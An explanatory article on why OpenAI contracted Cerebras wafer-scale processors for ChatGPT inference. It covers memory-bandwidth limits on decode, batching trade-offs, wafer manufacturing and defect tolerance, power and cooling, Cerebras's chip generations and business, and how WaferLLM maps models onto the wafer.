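# Why OpenAI chose Cerebras wafer-scale chips for ChatGPT inference

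## Why generating text is limited by memory speed

On 14 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would add 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras, which turns a whole silicon wafer into one processor. OpenAI (2026) said the purpose was faster responses and that the capacity would arrive in stages through 2028. Cerebras advertised responses up to 15 times faster than those of GPUs, the graphics processors that run most AI models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI commits to buying $10B+ worth of AI compute capacity from Cerebras* (2026) cited anonymous sources who valued the deal at more than $10 billion, while Cerebras gave a value of more than $20 billion in its May prospectus for its stock-market listing.

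A language model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. Running the trained model to get answers is called inference. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a short word. The chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for every new token, so the speed of generation depends mostly on how fast it can fetch them and less on how fast it can calculate.

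### Prefill and decode

When a user pastes 2,000 tokens of broken code into ChatGPT and asks what is wrong with it, the servers first run all 2,000 tokens through the model together, a step called prefill. Each layer of the model is mostly a few large tables of weights, and the chip multiplies every token's numbers by those tables. The chip uses each weight it fetches for all 2,000 tokens, so its multiplying circuits stay busy, and a chip with more of them finishes sooner. Prefill also produces the KV cache (for "key-value"), which stores intermediate results for each token at each layer so that the model can use them when processing later tokens instead of recalculating them. At the end of prefill, the model predicts the first token of its answer.

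Then decode begins. The chip feeds the new token back in, runs through all the layers again to get the second token, and repeats this until the answer ends. It cannot calculate token 300 before token 299, because token 299 is part of the input. (Prefill doesn't have this constraint, since the user has already written the whole prompt.) So each step of decode puts one token through the same enormous tables of weights, and the chip uses each weight it fetches only for that token, then doesn't need it again until the next step.

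In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) write that prefill, which processes the prompt, is often limited by computing speed, while decode, which generates the response, is limited by memory speed. Both work at Google, which makes its own AI chips and has no obvious reason to favor Cerebras. According to *FengHuang* (2025), a chip running the open model Qwen3 must fetch roughly 100 times as many bytes per arithmetic operation in decode as in prefill.

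Keeping the weights on the chip between tokens would solve the problem, but an ordinary GPU doesn't have enough on-chip memory to hold them. In a model from Meta's Llama family with 70 billion weights (also called parameters), each of the 80 layers takes up about 1.75 GB at 16 bits per weight, according to *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025). The GPU considered in the paper, Nvidia's H100, has a 50 MB on-chip cache. By the time the GPU reaches the last layer, it has overwritten the first, so it has to fetch all the weights again for the next token.

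### A ceiling on output speed

This gives a simple upper limit for a single request:

output speed ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data per second that can move between memory and the computing circuits. Cerebras's prospectus uses a 70-billion-parameter model as an example. At two bytes per weight, the model has 140 GB of weights, all of which must be moved for each token. Nvidia lists a bandwidth of 64 terabytes per second for its DGX B200, a server with eight Blackwell GPUs, which is 8 terabytes per second per GPU. Moving 140 GB at that rate takes 17.5 milliseconds, so a single request on one B200 can get at most about 57 tokens per second.

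Arithmetic takes up little of the time needed to generate a token. Each token requires about two operations per weight, or 140 billion in all. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from Nvidia's research arm, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) model a Blackwell-type chip that performs 2.25 quadrillion operations a second, enough to finish a token's arithmetic in about 0.06 milliseconds. They find that with few requests at a time, the multiplying circuits do useful work at 1% of their capacity or less.

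Cerebras lists a bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second for its current processor, the WSE-3, which is 2,625 times that of the B200 package. At that bandwidth, the formula gives a ceiling of 150,000 tokens per second, but the prospectus reports 2,457 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama, under 2% of the ceiling. One reason is that a WSE-3 has 44 GB of memory on the wafer, so 140 GB of weights would need at least four of them. Another is that once reading the weights takes only microseconds, small delays that were negligible next to the B200's 17.5 milliseconds take up most of the time.

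The same thing happens on a smaller scale among GPUs. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed single requests to models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia cards. The H100 reached only 19 to 31% of the speed its bandwidth allows, while the L4, a small card with far slower memory, reached 35 to 81%. Faster memory helps, but each further increase helps less, so the figure of 2,625 is not a speed-up.

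The gap in bandwidth comes from the type of memory. A GPU keeps the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor that send data over a connection of limited width. HBM has a large capacity, with 180 GB for each GPU in the DGX B200. SRAM is on the processor chip, next to the circuits that use it, and many parts of it can deliver data at once, but it takes up much more silicon per byte. The comparison by Davies and colleagues includes an SRAM-only chip of ordinary size with 117 terabytes per second of bandwidth and 512 MB of memory. The 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits would need more than 270 of these chips.

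Ma and Patterson argue that language models soon outgrew the SRAM on chips from the startups Cerebras and Groq, and that both companies had to add external memory later. They also see problems with HBM. From 2012 to 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, and the price of HBM per gigabyte rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025. Chip designers have responded with new processors that carry more SRAM. According to *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026), these designs share the premise that, during decode, a watt produces more tokens when used for bandwidth than when used for arithmetic.

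Speculative decoding is an exception to the formula. A small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass, much as it would process a prompt, so reading the weights once can yield more than one token. Cerebras's statement that decode "cannot be parallelized" is therefore a bit too strong. Cerebras itself offers to help customers with speculative decoding.

### Splitting a model over several chips

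GPU services run a 70-billion-parameter Llama model faster than 57 tokens per second, and the prospectus shows speeds of up to 164 for the big cloud companies. They usually do this by splitting the weights across several GPUs that all read at the same time. With eight B200 packages, each reads an eighth of the weights, the combined bandwidth is 64 terabytes per second, and the ceiling rises to about 457 tokens per second.

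But a GPU that holds an eighth of a table can only produce part of each result. The GPUs have to exchange their partial sums and add them up before any of them can start the next multiplication. Erdil counts four such exchanges per layer, or 320 per token in an 80-layer model. Each exchange takes longer when more GPUs take part, so past a certain number, adding GPUs slows the answer. For Llama 3 70B on H100s, he estimates that speed peaks at 234 tokens per second with 26 GPUs, and his formula implies that about 60% of the time for each token then goes to communication. He concludes that the delay between chips limits inference at scale more than memory bandwidth does, which differs somewhat from Cerebras's account.

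Davies and colleagues estimate far higher speeds than Erdil does, around 2,100 tokens per second for a model of the same size on 128 chips. They assume newer chips and weights of one byte instead of two, but most of the difference comes from their assumptions about delay. They allow 1.5 microseconds for an exchange among more than 16 chips, while Erdil estimates about 8 microseconds at 26 GPUs and more as GPUs are added. Davies and colleagues study the limits of the hardware and leave out software overhead. Erdil's estimate is closer to recorded speeds, since the best he cites for Llama 3 70B on Nvidia hardware in 2024 is about 150 tokens per second. Both studies agree that communication delay limits speed, and Davies and colleagues say that extra bandwidth is wasted unless delays fall to around a microsecond.

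Their numbers also explain most of the gap between 150,000 tokens per second and the measured 2,457. For a hypothetical wafer-sized chip, not the WSE-3, they assume 0.8 microseconds per exchange and three exchanges per layer. Over 80 layers, that is 240 exchanges taking 192 microseconds, which would limit a 70-billion-parameter model to about 5,200 tokens per second even if reading the weights took no time. That limit is only about twice the measured speed. This suggests that the wafer's size helps both by fitting more memory and by keeping messages between its parts on the silicon.

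### Batching

The example so far has only one user, but serving users one at a time would be too expensive for any company. Providers instead group requests from many users into a batch and read the weights once for all of them. In *Reiner Pope*, a lecture published by Dwarkesh Patel in 2026, Pope, who heads the chip startup MatX, says the cost per token can be a thousand times higher without batching. He compares the schedule to a train that leaves about every 20 milliseconds, whether or not it is full. Each trip generates one new token for every user in the batch.

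The 70-billion-parameter example shows why providers have a strong incentive to batch conversations. The KV cache limits the gain, because each conversation has its own and the chip has to read it at every step along with the weights. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate 1.3 GB of cache for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens with Llama 3 70B. A batch of 16 such conversations means reading 161 GB per step instead of 141 GB, which takes 20 milliseconds on one B200 package. Each user's maximum output speed falls by an eighth, from 57 to 50 tokens per second, while throughput (tokens per second for all users together) rises 14-fold to 800.

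Longer conversations need a larger cache. At 128,000 tokens the cache takes 42.9 GB, nearly a third as much as the weights. This lowers the ceiling for a single user to 44 tokens per second, and the weights and cache together no longer fit into the package's 180 GB. The cache is probably why accounts of large batches differ. In Pope's simple model, arithmetic becomes the limit once the batch is large enough, at around two or three thousand requests for a sparse model. But he leaves the cache out of that estimate and adds that long contexts can reverse the result. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) finds that inference stays memory bound even at large batch sizes.

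The trade-off between output speed and throughput becomes very steep when pushed further. In a model by Davies and colleagues, 128 chips handling short contexts can give one user about 2,100 tokens per second, or produce 822,000 tokens per second in total at 42 per user. The second arrangement cuts each user's speed by 98% but gives the operator nearly 400 times as many tokens to sell. Even a small reduction, from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second per user, improved throughput per watt almost 30-fold.

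GPU operators therefore have a strong reason to serve each user slowly, in large batches. Customers who want speed have to pay for the capacity that smaller batches leave unused, and Pope's interviewer mentions coding tools that charge six times the price for two and a half times the speed. SRAM allows higher speeds, but the trade-off between speed and cost remains. Davies and colleagues find SRAM-only and wafer-scale designs nearly ten times less cost-effective than the alternatives when users are content with low speeds. They work for Nvidia, but their explanation, that such designs have little room for the caches of a large batch, is hard to dispute.

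Most large recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V3, an open Chinese model, has about 700 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. Only those active weights are read from memory for each token. At one byte per weight and 8 terabytes per second, a single request could therefore get about 216 tokens per second, compared with about 11 for a conventional model of the same size, which reads all its weights for every token.

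Much of this advantage disappears in a batch, because different tokens need different experts. Under Erdil's formula, which assumes that tokens are assigned to experts at random, a model that uses one expert in eight reads an eighth of its expert weights for one request, two thirds for a batch of 8 and nearly all of them for a batch of 32. The memory also has to hold every expert all the time. Operators therefore spread the experts over many GPUs, any of which may have to send tokens to any other. According to Pope, this works well inside one Nvidia rack of 72 GPUs but badly across two, because the links between racks are about eight times slower. A mixture-of-experts model is a poor fit for a memory as small as the wafer's, because it needs a lot of capacity but little bandwidth per token.

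### Three ways to measure the wait

Everything above concerns output speed, the rate at which one user receives tokens during decode. Users also notice the delay before output starts, called time to first token. The IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft from the internet's main standards body, includes network transmission, login checks, queueing and prefill in this delay. More memory bandwidth does little to shorten any of these. Nvidia defines the total time for a request as the time to first token plus the time to generate the rest.

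The distinction matters more for reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer, because their first token may be one that the user never sees. Artificial Analysis, a firm that measures the speed of AI services, therefore includes a separate "time to first answer token" in its *Benchmarking Methodology*, which counts the time spent thinking.

Suppose the user with the broken code waits one second for the first token, and the model then generates 2,000 reasoning tokens and a 500-token answer. It also spends 30 seconds running the program's tests. The table compares generation speeds of 57 tokens per second and an illustrative 1,000.

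| What the user waits for | At 57 tokens/s | At 1,000 tokens/s | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 1 s | 1 s | none |
| First visible word of the answer | 36 s | 3 s | 12× |
| Complete answer, without the tests | 45 s | 3.5 s | 13× |
| Complete task, with the tests | 75 s | 33.5 s | 2.2× |

Output speed rises 17.5-fold in this example, but that figure does not appear in the last column. Differing definitions of output speed can also cause confusion. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* now divides the number of output tokens by the full duration of the request, including the wait for the first token. Under this definition, the faster service is rated at 714 tokens per second, although it streams 1,000 per second once it has started.

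## 2015 to 2024: making one processor from a whole silicon wafer

Cerebras's five founders started out in 2015 betting that AI would need a new type of chip, and that moving data would limit its speed more than calculating. Data moves much faster within a chip than between chips, so they wanted the largest chip possible, which meant leaving the wafer in one piece. Cerebras says in its prospectus that nobody at the company knew at first how to manufacture, power or cool such a chip, and that every earlier attempt to sell one had failed.

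### Why chips are small

A wafer is a disc of silicon, usually 300 millimeters across. A lithography machine projects the pattern for one chip onto a small rectangle of the wafer, then moves over and repeats it until identical rectangles, called dies, cover the disc. The factory repeats this process for each layer of transistors and wiring. It then tests the dies, saws the wafer apart along the empty strips between them (the scribe lines) and packages the dies that work. The largest pattern a machine can project is 858 square millimeters, according to *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Nvidia's H100 chip, at 814 square millimeters, is close to that limit.

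Every wafer has some defects, scattered roughly at random. Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) uses a reported rate of 0.001 defects per square millimeter for the 5-nanometer process at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its wafers. If a single defect were enough to ruin a chip, about 44% of dies the size of an H100 would still be usable. The WSE-3 measures 46,225 square millimeters and would have 46 defects on average, so the chance of making one without any defects is about one in 100 billion billion.

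When a wafer is cut into dies, the manufacturer can throw away the bad ones and sell the rest. In the 1980s, Trilogy Systems tried to make a chip without cutting up the wafer. The company wanted to build an IBM-compatible mainframe around a chip 2.5 inches on a side, according to *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-Based Systems* (Kundu, Kaur and colleagues, 2025). Trilogy never brought the chip to market. Cerebras's WSE-3 has more than eleven times the area of that chip.

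### Wiring the dies together

Cerebras still prints its wafers one rectangle at a time, because the lithography machine can't print the whole wafer at once. A WSE-3 consists of 84 identical dies in a 12-by-7 grid, each about 550 square millimeters. On an ordinary wafer, these dies would not be connected to each other.

Cerebras and TSMC found a way to continue the metal wiring across the scribe lines. WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine*, an article about the first generation, explains that the exposures for neighboring dies overlap slightly so that their wires meet. Because a signal to the next die travels less than a millimeter and stays on silicon, sending it takes about a tenth of the power needed to reach a separate chip. With the dies wired together, software can mostly ignore the borders between them. The factory then trims the round wafer to a square 21.5 centimeters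 on a side, which keeps about 65% of its area.

### Switching off the defects

The joined wafer still has the 46 defects. To work around them, Cerebras borrowed a method from memory chip makers, who have long built in spare cells to replace bad ones. It divided the wafer into a huge number of small processors, called cores, each about 0.05 square millimeters. When a core is faulty, Cerebras switches it off and uses spare links to connect a nearby spare core in its place, so the software always has a complete grid of cores to run on.

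If TSMC makes two wafers at the defect rate above and cuts one into 72 dies the size of an H100, with no spare parts, about 59 defects land on those dies. Some dies get more than one defect, so around 40 of the 72 must be discarded, or 56% of the silicon. The other wafer stays whole and has 970,000 cores. Its 46 defects disable at most 46 cores, or 0.005% of them. Discarding a die wastes 814 square millimeters of silicon, about 16,000 times as much as the 0.05 square millimeters lost when a core is disabled.

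GPUs have spare cores too. Nvidia activates 132 of the H100's 144 large cores, so it can still sell a die with a few bad ones. Cerebras puts a GPU core at about 6 square millimeters and calculates that defects waste 164 times more silicon on a wafer of GPUs than on a WSE-3. The company acknowledges that this calculation is simplified, because up to half of a chip's area may be caches, memory controllers and wiring instead of cores.

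The ratio also matters less than it seems. Nvidia disables 8% of the H100's cores as standard, and Cerebras disables 7% of the WSE-3's (70,000 of 970,000), so customers of both companies can use almost the same share of the cores. Small cores make a chip of this size possible, but they don't make it use silicon much more efficiently than a GPU does.

Cerebras keeps 70,000 cores in reserve for an expected 46 defects, which is a bit odd. The first generation had only about 1.5% extra cores, and *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)* (Cutress, 2021) reported that even this had proved far too many. Cerebras may have enlarged the reserve because defects sometimes come in clusters, and a spare only helps if it is close to the fault. Cerebras concedes that a bad enough cluster could still disable the whole chip.

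The rerouting also costs money. According to Xie and colleagues, Cerebras orders new masks for the upper metal layers with every batch of wafers, so that the wiring avoids that batch's defects. As a result, nearly 100% of the wafers are good enough to go into a machine. For ordinary processors close to the maximum die size, Xie and colleagues estimate that typically well below 50% of the dies are good.

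### Power, packaging and cooling

Cerebras also had to mount the wafer on a circuit board without cracking it. Silicon and the board expand by different amounts as they heat up. On a normal chip the difference is tiny, but over 21.5 centimeters it is enough to crack the wafer. Cerebras therefore designed a flexible connector between the two that absorbs the movement while keeping them electrically connected. No standard package or assembly tool existed for something this large, so the company developed those too.

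The WSE-3 draws about 25 kilowatts at around 1 volt, so it needs about 25,000 amperes of current. A circuit board normally brings in power from the sides through flat layers of copper, but no practical amount of copper could carry that much current to the middle of the wafer. Cerebras therefore delivers power vertically, using 84 power converters behind the wafer, one for each die. Each converter feeds the silicon directly in front of it.

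All of this power turns into heat, roughly 50 watts per square centimeter. Cerebras cools the wafer with water because air blown across it would be hot before it reached the far side. A copper plate with fine water channels presses against the silicon, and the two can slide against each other as they expand. Xie and colleagues find this cooling demanding by current standards. The system needs about 100 liters of water per minute, nearly three times as much per kilowatt as Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, and the water has to arrive at about 21°C. Nvidia's rack accepts water at up to 45°C, which many data centers can supply for much of the year without running chillers. Cerebras has a large chiller plant at its Oklahoma site to cool the water.

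The CS-3 is the complete machine, with one WSE-3 and its power supplies, pumps and network connections. It takes up about a third of a standard rack. TSMC charges around $20,000 for the wafer, and Xie and colleagues think the custom power converters cost nearly as much.

### Cores, memory and mesh

Each core on the WSE-3 has an arithmetic unit, about 48 KB of SRAM and a router with links to the cores above, below, left and right. The wafer has no other memory. The advertised 44 GB is the combined SRAM of all 900,000 cores, and a core can get data from another core's SRAM only as a message.

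The bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second is also a sum across 900,000 cores. Each core gets about 23 gigabytes per second, which is slower than the main memory of an ordinary laptop. But all the cores can read at once, and each has so little memory that it can read all of it in about 2 microseconds. A B200 package needs more than 20 milliseconds to read its 180 GB of HBM once. The full 21 petabytes per second is available only when the data each core needs is already in its own memory, so speed depends heavily on how the software lays out a model.

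Each multiplying unit on Cerebras's second-generation wafer could draw on 12 KB of stored data at full speed, according to Gwennap's 2022 analysis, *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture*. The figure for Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, was 128 bytes.

The links between cores form a two-dimensional mesh, like a street grid. Cores exchange messages as short as a single number, and the hardware forwards them without software. Messages to a neighbor are very fast, but a message from one corner of the wafer to the opposite one passes through roughly 1,900 cores. Cerebras's compiler therefore assigns each layer of a neural network to its own region and places consecutive layers next to each other where possible, so that results travel only a short way.

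The mesh ends at the edge of the wafer, where twelve network connections together carry 150 gigabytes per second, 140,000 times less than the memory bandwidth on the wafer. Xie and colleagues call these links the weakest part of the design. The links are hard to improve because a chip's edge has room for a limited number of connections, and a large square has little edge for its area.

### Three generations

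Cerebras has kept the size of the chip the same since 2019 and moved it to newer TSMC processes, which print smaller transistors.

| | WSE-1 | WSE-2 | WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | August 2019 | April 2021 | March 2024 |
| Process | 16 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
| Transistors | 1.2 trillion | 2.6 trillion | 4 trillion |
| Cores | 400,000 | 850,000 | 900,000 |
| SRAM | 18 GB | 40 GB | 44 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 9 PB/s | 20 PB/s | 21 PB/s |
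| System | CS-1 | CS-2 | CS-3 |

The WSE-2 more than doubled nearly every specification of the WSE-1. The WSE-3 has over 50% more transistors than the WSE-2, but only 10% more memory and 5% more bandwidth. Cerebras seems to have used most of the new transistors to let each core do more arithmetic at once. That made sense for training, the WSE-3's main purpose when it came out. But the chip was hardly better than the WSE-2 at decode, because it had so little extra bandwidth.

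### Comparing the WSE-3 with a B200

Nvidia's B200 package contains two dies. Cerebras uses a single die for comparison when it says the WSE-3 is 58 times larger, but the whole package when it says the WSE-3 has 19 times the transistors, 250 times the on-chip memory and 2,625 times the bandwidth. The table uses the package throughout and adds some measures that Cerebras leaves out.

| | WSE-3 | B200 package | Ratio |
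|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon area | 46,225 mm² | about 1,600 mm² | 29 |
| Transistors | 4 trillion | 208 billion | 19 |
| On-chip memory | 44 GB | about 0.18 GB | 250 |
| All memory, including HBM | 44 GB | 180 GB | 0.24 |
| Memory bandwidth | 21,000 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2,625 |
| Dense 16-bit arithmetic | about 15.6 petaflops | about 2.25 petaflops | 7 |
| Links to other chips | 0.15 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s, both directions together | 0.08 |

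Cerebras advertises 125 petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) for the WSE-3, eight times the figure in the table. The higher figure relies on sparsity. A Cerebras core can skip multiplications by zero, so if seven out of every eight weights are zero, it carries out only one of every eight multiplications counted. Xie and colleagues divide by eight to get 15.6 petaflops of dense arithmetic, in which no multiplications are skipped. Nvidia also publishes sparse figures, but they are only twice its dense ones. Most language models have few weights that are exactly zero, so the dense figure is more useful.

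Per unit of area, the WSE-3 has about 90 times the memory bandwidth of a B200 but only a quarter of the arithmetic throughput. Its arithmetic throughput is lower because SRAM takes up about half of the silicon, and because cores small enough for the wafer to tolerate defects are less efficient at arithmetic than the large blocks in a GPU.

### A small market and one large customer

Cerebras delivered its first systems in 2020, and most of the early buyers were laboratories. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center bought two CS-1s with a $5 million grant, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory connected one to its Lassen supercomputer. Pharmaceutical companies such as AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK used the machines for biological research. Gwennap observed in 2022 that Cerebras promoted its systems for training enormous AI models, but customers had mainly used them for scientific computing and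 niche AI applications. Fluid simulations suit the mesh well because each point in the simulated space mostly affects its neighbors, but few organizations need a machine costing $2 million or more to run them.

Cerebras's revenue in 2022 was $24.6 million, about the price of ten systems. The founders say the market wasn't ready because few organizations trained large models and GPUs were not yet the bottleneck. That is probably true, but the chip's strengths also didn't suit training, which, like prefill, tends to depend more on arithmetic than on memory bandwidth. Gwennap wrote that Cerebras had kept the chip's arithmetic speed secret for years because it was lower than that of leading GPUs for the same power or area.

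The price made this worse, because two CS-3s cost an estimated $5 million and a similar-sized rack of 32 H100s cost $1.4 million. In dense 16-bit arithmetic the two were about equal, at 31 petaflops for the CS-3s and 32 for the H100s. Kundu and colleagues credit the CS-3s with nearly eight times as much, but they compare the sparse figure for Cerebras with a dense one for the H100. To justify the higher price, a buyer would have needed a model in which a large share of the values were zero. In its announcement of the WSE-3, carried by EDACafe as *Cerebras Systems Unveils World’s Fastest AI Chip with Whopping 4 Trillion Transistors*, Cerebras promised that sparsity would speed up training by up to eight times.

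Models also outgrew the wafer's memory. In 2022 nearly all had fewer than 20 billion weights and fit into the 40 GB of a WSE-2. For larger models, Cerebras sold a cabinet called MemoryX, which stored the weights in ordinary memory and streamed them to the wafer one layer at a time. Streaming the 140 GB of a model with 70 billion weights at 150 GB per second takes about a second. This is tolerable in training, where one pass serves a very large batch, but a chatbot that worked this way would give a single user about one token per second.

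G42, an AI firm from Abu Dhabi, changed Cerebras's fortunes. Laboratories bought one or two machines, but G42 ordered entire supercomputers, which it named Condor Galaxy. The third contains 64 CS-3s, according to TechPowerUp. Kundu and colleagues estimate that each CS-3 costs $2 million to $3 million, so the machines in that supercomputer would cost $128 million to $192 million at full price, more than Cerebras's entire 2023 revenue of $78.7 million.

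Cerebras's revenue rose to $290.3 million in 2024 and $510 million in 2025. According to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*, about 86% of 2025 revenue still came from two Abu Dhabi organizations, G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Cerebras had begun selling inference by then, but most of its revenue came from hardware.

### The WSE-3 Turbo and the CS-4

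On 18 August 2026, Cerebras (2026) introduced the CS-4, a rack with three WSE-3 Turbo processors. The Turbo is the same 5-nanometer chip as the WSE-3, with the same number of transistors and cores, but it runs at twice the clock speed. The Next Web, citing The Register, reports an increase from roughly 1.4 to 2.8 gigahertz. Memory bandwidth and everything else that depends on the clock also doubled, while the amount of memory on each wafer stayed the same.

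| | CS-3 | CS-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 1 WSE-3 | 3 WSE-3 Turbo |
| SRAM per wafer | 44 GB | 44 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per wafer | 21 PB/s | 43 PB/s |
| Sparse 16-bit arithmetic per wafer | 125 petaflops | 250 petaflops |
| Off-wafer links per wafer | 150 GB/s | 300 GB/s |
| Delay between wafers | 5 µs | 2 µs over direct links |
| Power | 23 to 27 kW | 120 to 140 kW (estimated) |

Cerebras still advertises the sparse figure. On its current product page, *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* (2026), it uses the 250 petaflops to claim 56 times the compute of Nvidia's B300, the successor to the B200. The Next Web estimates the Turbo's dense compute at 25 petaflops, and it would be about 31 if the WSE-3's eight-to-one sparse-to-dense ratio still applies.

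Running a chip faster usually requires a higher voltage, and power then rises more steeply than speed. Cerebras avoided most of the voltage increase by improving the power supply. Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026), which covers a talk at the Hot Chips conference, explains that the last power converters now sit half a millimeter from the wafer, compared with about 50 millimeters in a typical GPU system. The current no longer crosses a circuit board between the converters and the wafer, so less power is lost as heat. This lets the CS-4 deliver nearly twice the power at almost the same voltage.

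Cerebras did not publish the Turbo's power consumption at launch, and outside estimates differ. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026) doubles the 27 kilowatts it lists for the older chip to get 54 kilowatts per wafer, or 162 for a rack of three. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, start from 23 kilowatts for a CS-3 and estimate 125 to 135 kilowatts for the rack, or 42 to 45 per wafer. The Register's range of 120 to 140 kilowatts is closer to their estimate. Xie, Shan and Chu conclude that performance per watt has improved slightly at best, because speed and power rose together. Cerebras advertises up to ten times the throughput per watt of the CS-3, a figure based partly on its own projections.

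The rest of the machine is new. Each wafer sits in a module that Cerebras calls a backpack, with its own power conversion, cooling and network connections. Technicians first install the front of the rack, which holds the power supplies, and then plug three backpacks into the rear. Each backpack has half as many components as the equivalent part of a CS-3, and technicians can replace a backpack without draining the cooling system. The rack no longer contains pumps and heat exchangers because newer data centers provide them centrally.

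Wafers can now also connect directly to each other instead of through network switches, which cuts the delay from 3 microseconds to 2. Xie and colleagues consider this a modest improvement because several competitors quote switch delays in nanoseconds.

The 44 GB limit will take longer to overcome. Cerebras plans a new wafer for the CS-5 in 2027. With the CS-6, it intends to stack DRAM, the denser memory used in HBM, on top of the wafer. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) suggests that the CS-6 may then carry less SRAM and use the freed area for arithmetic.

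Cerebras said in August that the first CS-4s would ship before the end of September. In mid-November, mass production was still about to begin, according to *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026), a report in the Chinese financial newspaper Securities Times (证券时报). Most of the Cerebras machines that ran OpenAI's models in 2026 were therefore probably CS-3s.

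## 2024 and 2025: running language models from memory on the wafer

When Cerebras's customers train a large model, the MemoryX cabinet stores the weights and sends them to the wafer one layer at a time. *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes how the wafer then sends back corrections, which MemoryX uses to update its copy. Sending the weights layer by layer is far too slow for a chatbot, which needs all of them again for every token.

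In August 2024, Cerebras launched an inference service that loads a model's weights into the wafer's SRAM once and keeps them there. In *Wafer-Scale AI*, a talk at the Hot Chips conference on launch day, Cerebras's chief technology officer reported speeds of 1,800 tokens per second for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 450 for the 70-billion-parameter version (Lie, 2024). The fastest service he listed on Nvidia's eight-GPU H100 servers reached 86 tokens per second with the larger model.

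Cerebras had announced the same chip in March for training, so the speed came from a new way of using it. The 2026 prospectus gives a speed of 2,457 tokens per second, again for a 70-billion-parameter Llama on the WSE-3, which is more than five times the launch speed. Better software probably explains most of the increase. Lie's planned improvements included speculative decoding and storing weights in fewer bits.

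### A region of the wafer for each layer

Cerebras gives each layer of a model its own region of a wafer, whereas GPU services usually split every layer over several chips. The layer's weights and KV cache are stored in the SRAM of that region's cores. Each token's intermediate results, called activations, move from one region to the one beside it. The last region produces the next token, which goes back to the first region. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 8B takes up 16 GB and fits on one wafer. The 70B version needs four wafers, with 20 layers on each.

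With this layout, a single token never uses the full 21 petabytes per second, because only the region processing it reads weights for it. A core needs about 2 microseconds to read its entire memory. The 8-billion-parameter model fills a little over a third of the wafer's memory, so if the compiler spreads it evenly, each layer takes about 0.8 microseconds to read and all 32 layers take about 24 microseconds. That would allow about 41,000 tokens per second, far below the 1.3 million you get by dividing the wafer's total bandwidth by the model's 16 GB.

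At the launch speed of 1,800 tokens per second, each token took 556 microseconds, so reading the weights accounted for only about 4% of that time. The rest must have gone to arithmetic, software overhead and messages between cores.

### Spreading a matrix over the mesh

An 8-billion-parameter Llama contains many matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. If the software divides one of them into tiles, one for each core in a 420-by-420 square, each core holds only about 95 weights and about ten of the numbers that represent the token, which it multiplies by those weights. A WSE-2 core can do one multiplication per clock cycle, so it finishes its tile in less than a tenth of a microsecond.

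At that point each core has only part of the result. Each number in the result is the sum of contributions from all 420 cores in a column, and the cores have to add these up before the next multiplication can start. If each core adds its part to a running total and passes it to its neighbor, the 420 additions happen one after another and take several times as long as the multiplications. Using more cores shrinks the tiles but lengthens the columns, so beyond some point it slows the model down.

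He, Huang and colleagues (2025), from the University of Edinburgh and Microsoft Research, designed the inference software in *WaferLLM* around this problem. They wrote about 7,000 lines of code in Cerebras's own programming language. WaferLLM adds up the fragments in a tree. It divides a column into groups of about 20 cores, sums each group at one core, and then combines the group totals. This shortens the longest chain of additions from about 420 to about 40, or twice the square root of 420. The messages still cross the same distance, but the routers can forward them without stopping for an addition at every core.

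A tree with more levels would shorten the chain further, but it would need more routes, which are scarce. *Wafer-Scale AI Compute*, a SIGOPS article by the WaferLLM team, explains that a WSE-2 router can address at most 32 destinations directly. Software on the cores in between has to relay messages to any others. The article reports that the tree makes these multiplications 2.5 to 3 times faster than the methods common on GPU clusters.

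WaferLLM also avoids rearranging data between multiplications. The result of one multiplication comes out along the other axis of the grid, and transposing it would mean sending data from corner to corner of the region. The software instead stores the next matrix already transposed, so it lines up with the result without moving it.

The KV cache causes a different problem, because each core has only 48 KB of memory. GPU software adds each new token's entries at the end of the cache. On the wafer, this puts all the new entries on the same row of cores, which fills up while other rows still have space. In tests by He and colleagues, Llama 3 8B ran out of memory after 382 tokens this way. In WaferLLM, each row passes its oldest entries to the row above when new ones arrive, which raised the limit to 137,548 tokens.

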